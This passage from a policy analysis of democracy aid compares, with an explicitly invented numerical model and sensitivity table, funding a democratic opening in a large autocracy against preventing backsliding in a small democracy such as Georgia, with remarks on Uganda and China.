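| China | $30 million, plus billions of dollars in lost chip sales | A steady audience for independent news, safe archives, and no Western maintenance of police databases | Police start arresting people for using a funded tool: withdraw it and warn users |

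A reason to stop one part of a programme is seldom a reason to stop all of it. If the Ugandan army installs Kainerugaba, donors should stop training officials who handle police data, but defence lawyers will need more money than before.

### Opening one country or keeping another open

Suppose a donor can spend $50 million over five years on one of two programmes. The first raises an autocracy's yearly chance of a democratic opening from 2% to 2.2%. The second reduces a backsliding democracy's chance of becoming an autocracy within five years from 40% to 35%. The autocracy has 50 million people, about as many as Uganda, and the democracy has 4 million, about as many as Georgia. The effects are invented, though the 2% starting figure roughly fits the historical record, in which about 5% of autocracies ended each year and fewer than half of those became democracies.

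Over five years, the first programme raises the chance of an opening from 9.6% to 10.5%, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. The second gains 5 points. Neither success lasts for certain, because the autocracy might have opened later anyway and the democracy might still close later. If an autocracy opens with yearly chance *o* and a democracy closes with yearly chance *c*, being a democracy at the end of the programme is worth this many extra democratic years over the next 30:

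[1 − (1 − *o* − *c*)^30] / (*o* + *c*)

With *o* at 2% and *c* at 3%, the answer is 15.7 years. Multiplying it by each programme's gain gives the first row of the table. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Opening: months of democracy gained per person | Prevention: months gained per person | Opening: total, million person-years | Prevention: total, million person-years |
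|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.7 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| Prevention cuts the risk by 1 point instead of 5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| The rescued democracy stays fragile, with a 10% yearly chance of closing | 1.7 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| Prevention has a one-in-five chance of backfiring and adding 10 points to the risk | 1.7 | 3.8 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Autocracies become ten times harder to open, and the opening programme still adds a tenth to the chance | 0.2 | 11.7 | 1.0 | 3.9 |

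Prevention does more good per person in every row, but the opening programme does more good in total in every row except the last, because the autocracy has over 12 times as many people. A donor who expects AI to entrench autocracies soon should therefore favour prevention, even in small countries. A donor who thinks the effect of digital repression will stay small should give more weight to population.

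The assumption about prevention is the weakest, since Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues linked democracy aid much more strongly to improving democracy than to preventing its decline. If prevention cuts the risk by less than 0.9 points, it no longer has an advantage even per person.

Timing matters as much as the choice of country. If Georgia closes completely, the same $50 million would have to fund an opening programme in a country of 4 million people. Under the first row's assumptions, that would gain 0.6 million person-years instead of 3.1 million.

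Because China has 1.4 billion people, almost any programme there can look worthwhile. Raising the yearly chance of an opening from 2% to about 2.007% would match the 7.2 million person-years in the first row. Nobody could detect so small an effect, or tell whether a programme had raised or lowered the chance. A donor should fund work on China for results it can observe, such as keeping a Uyghur exile safe from deportation.
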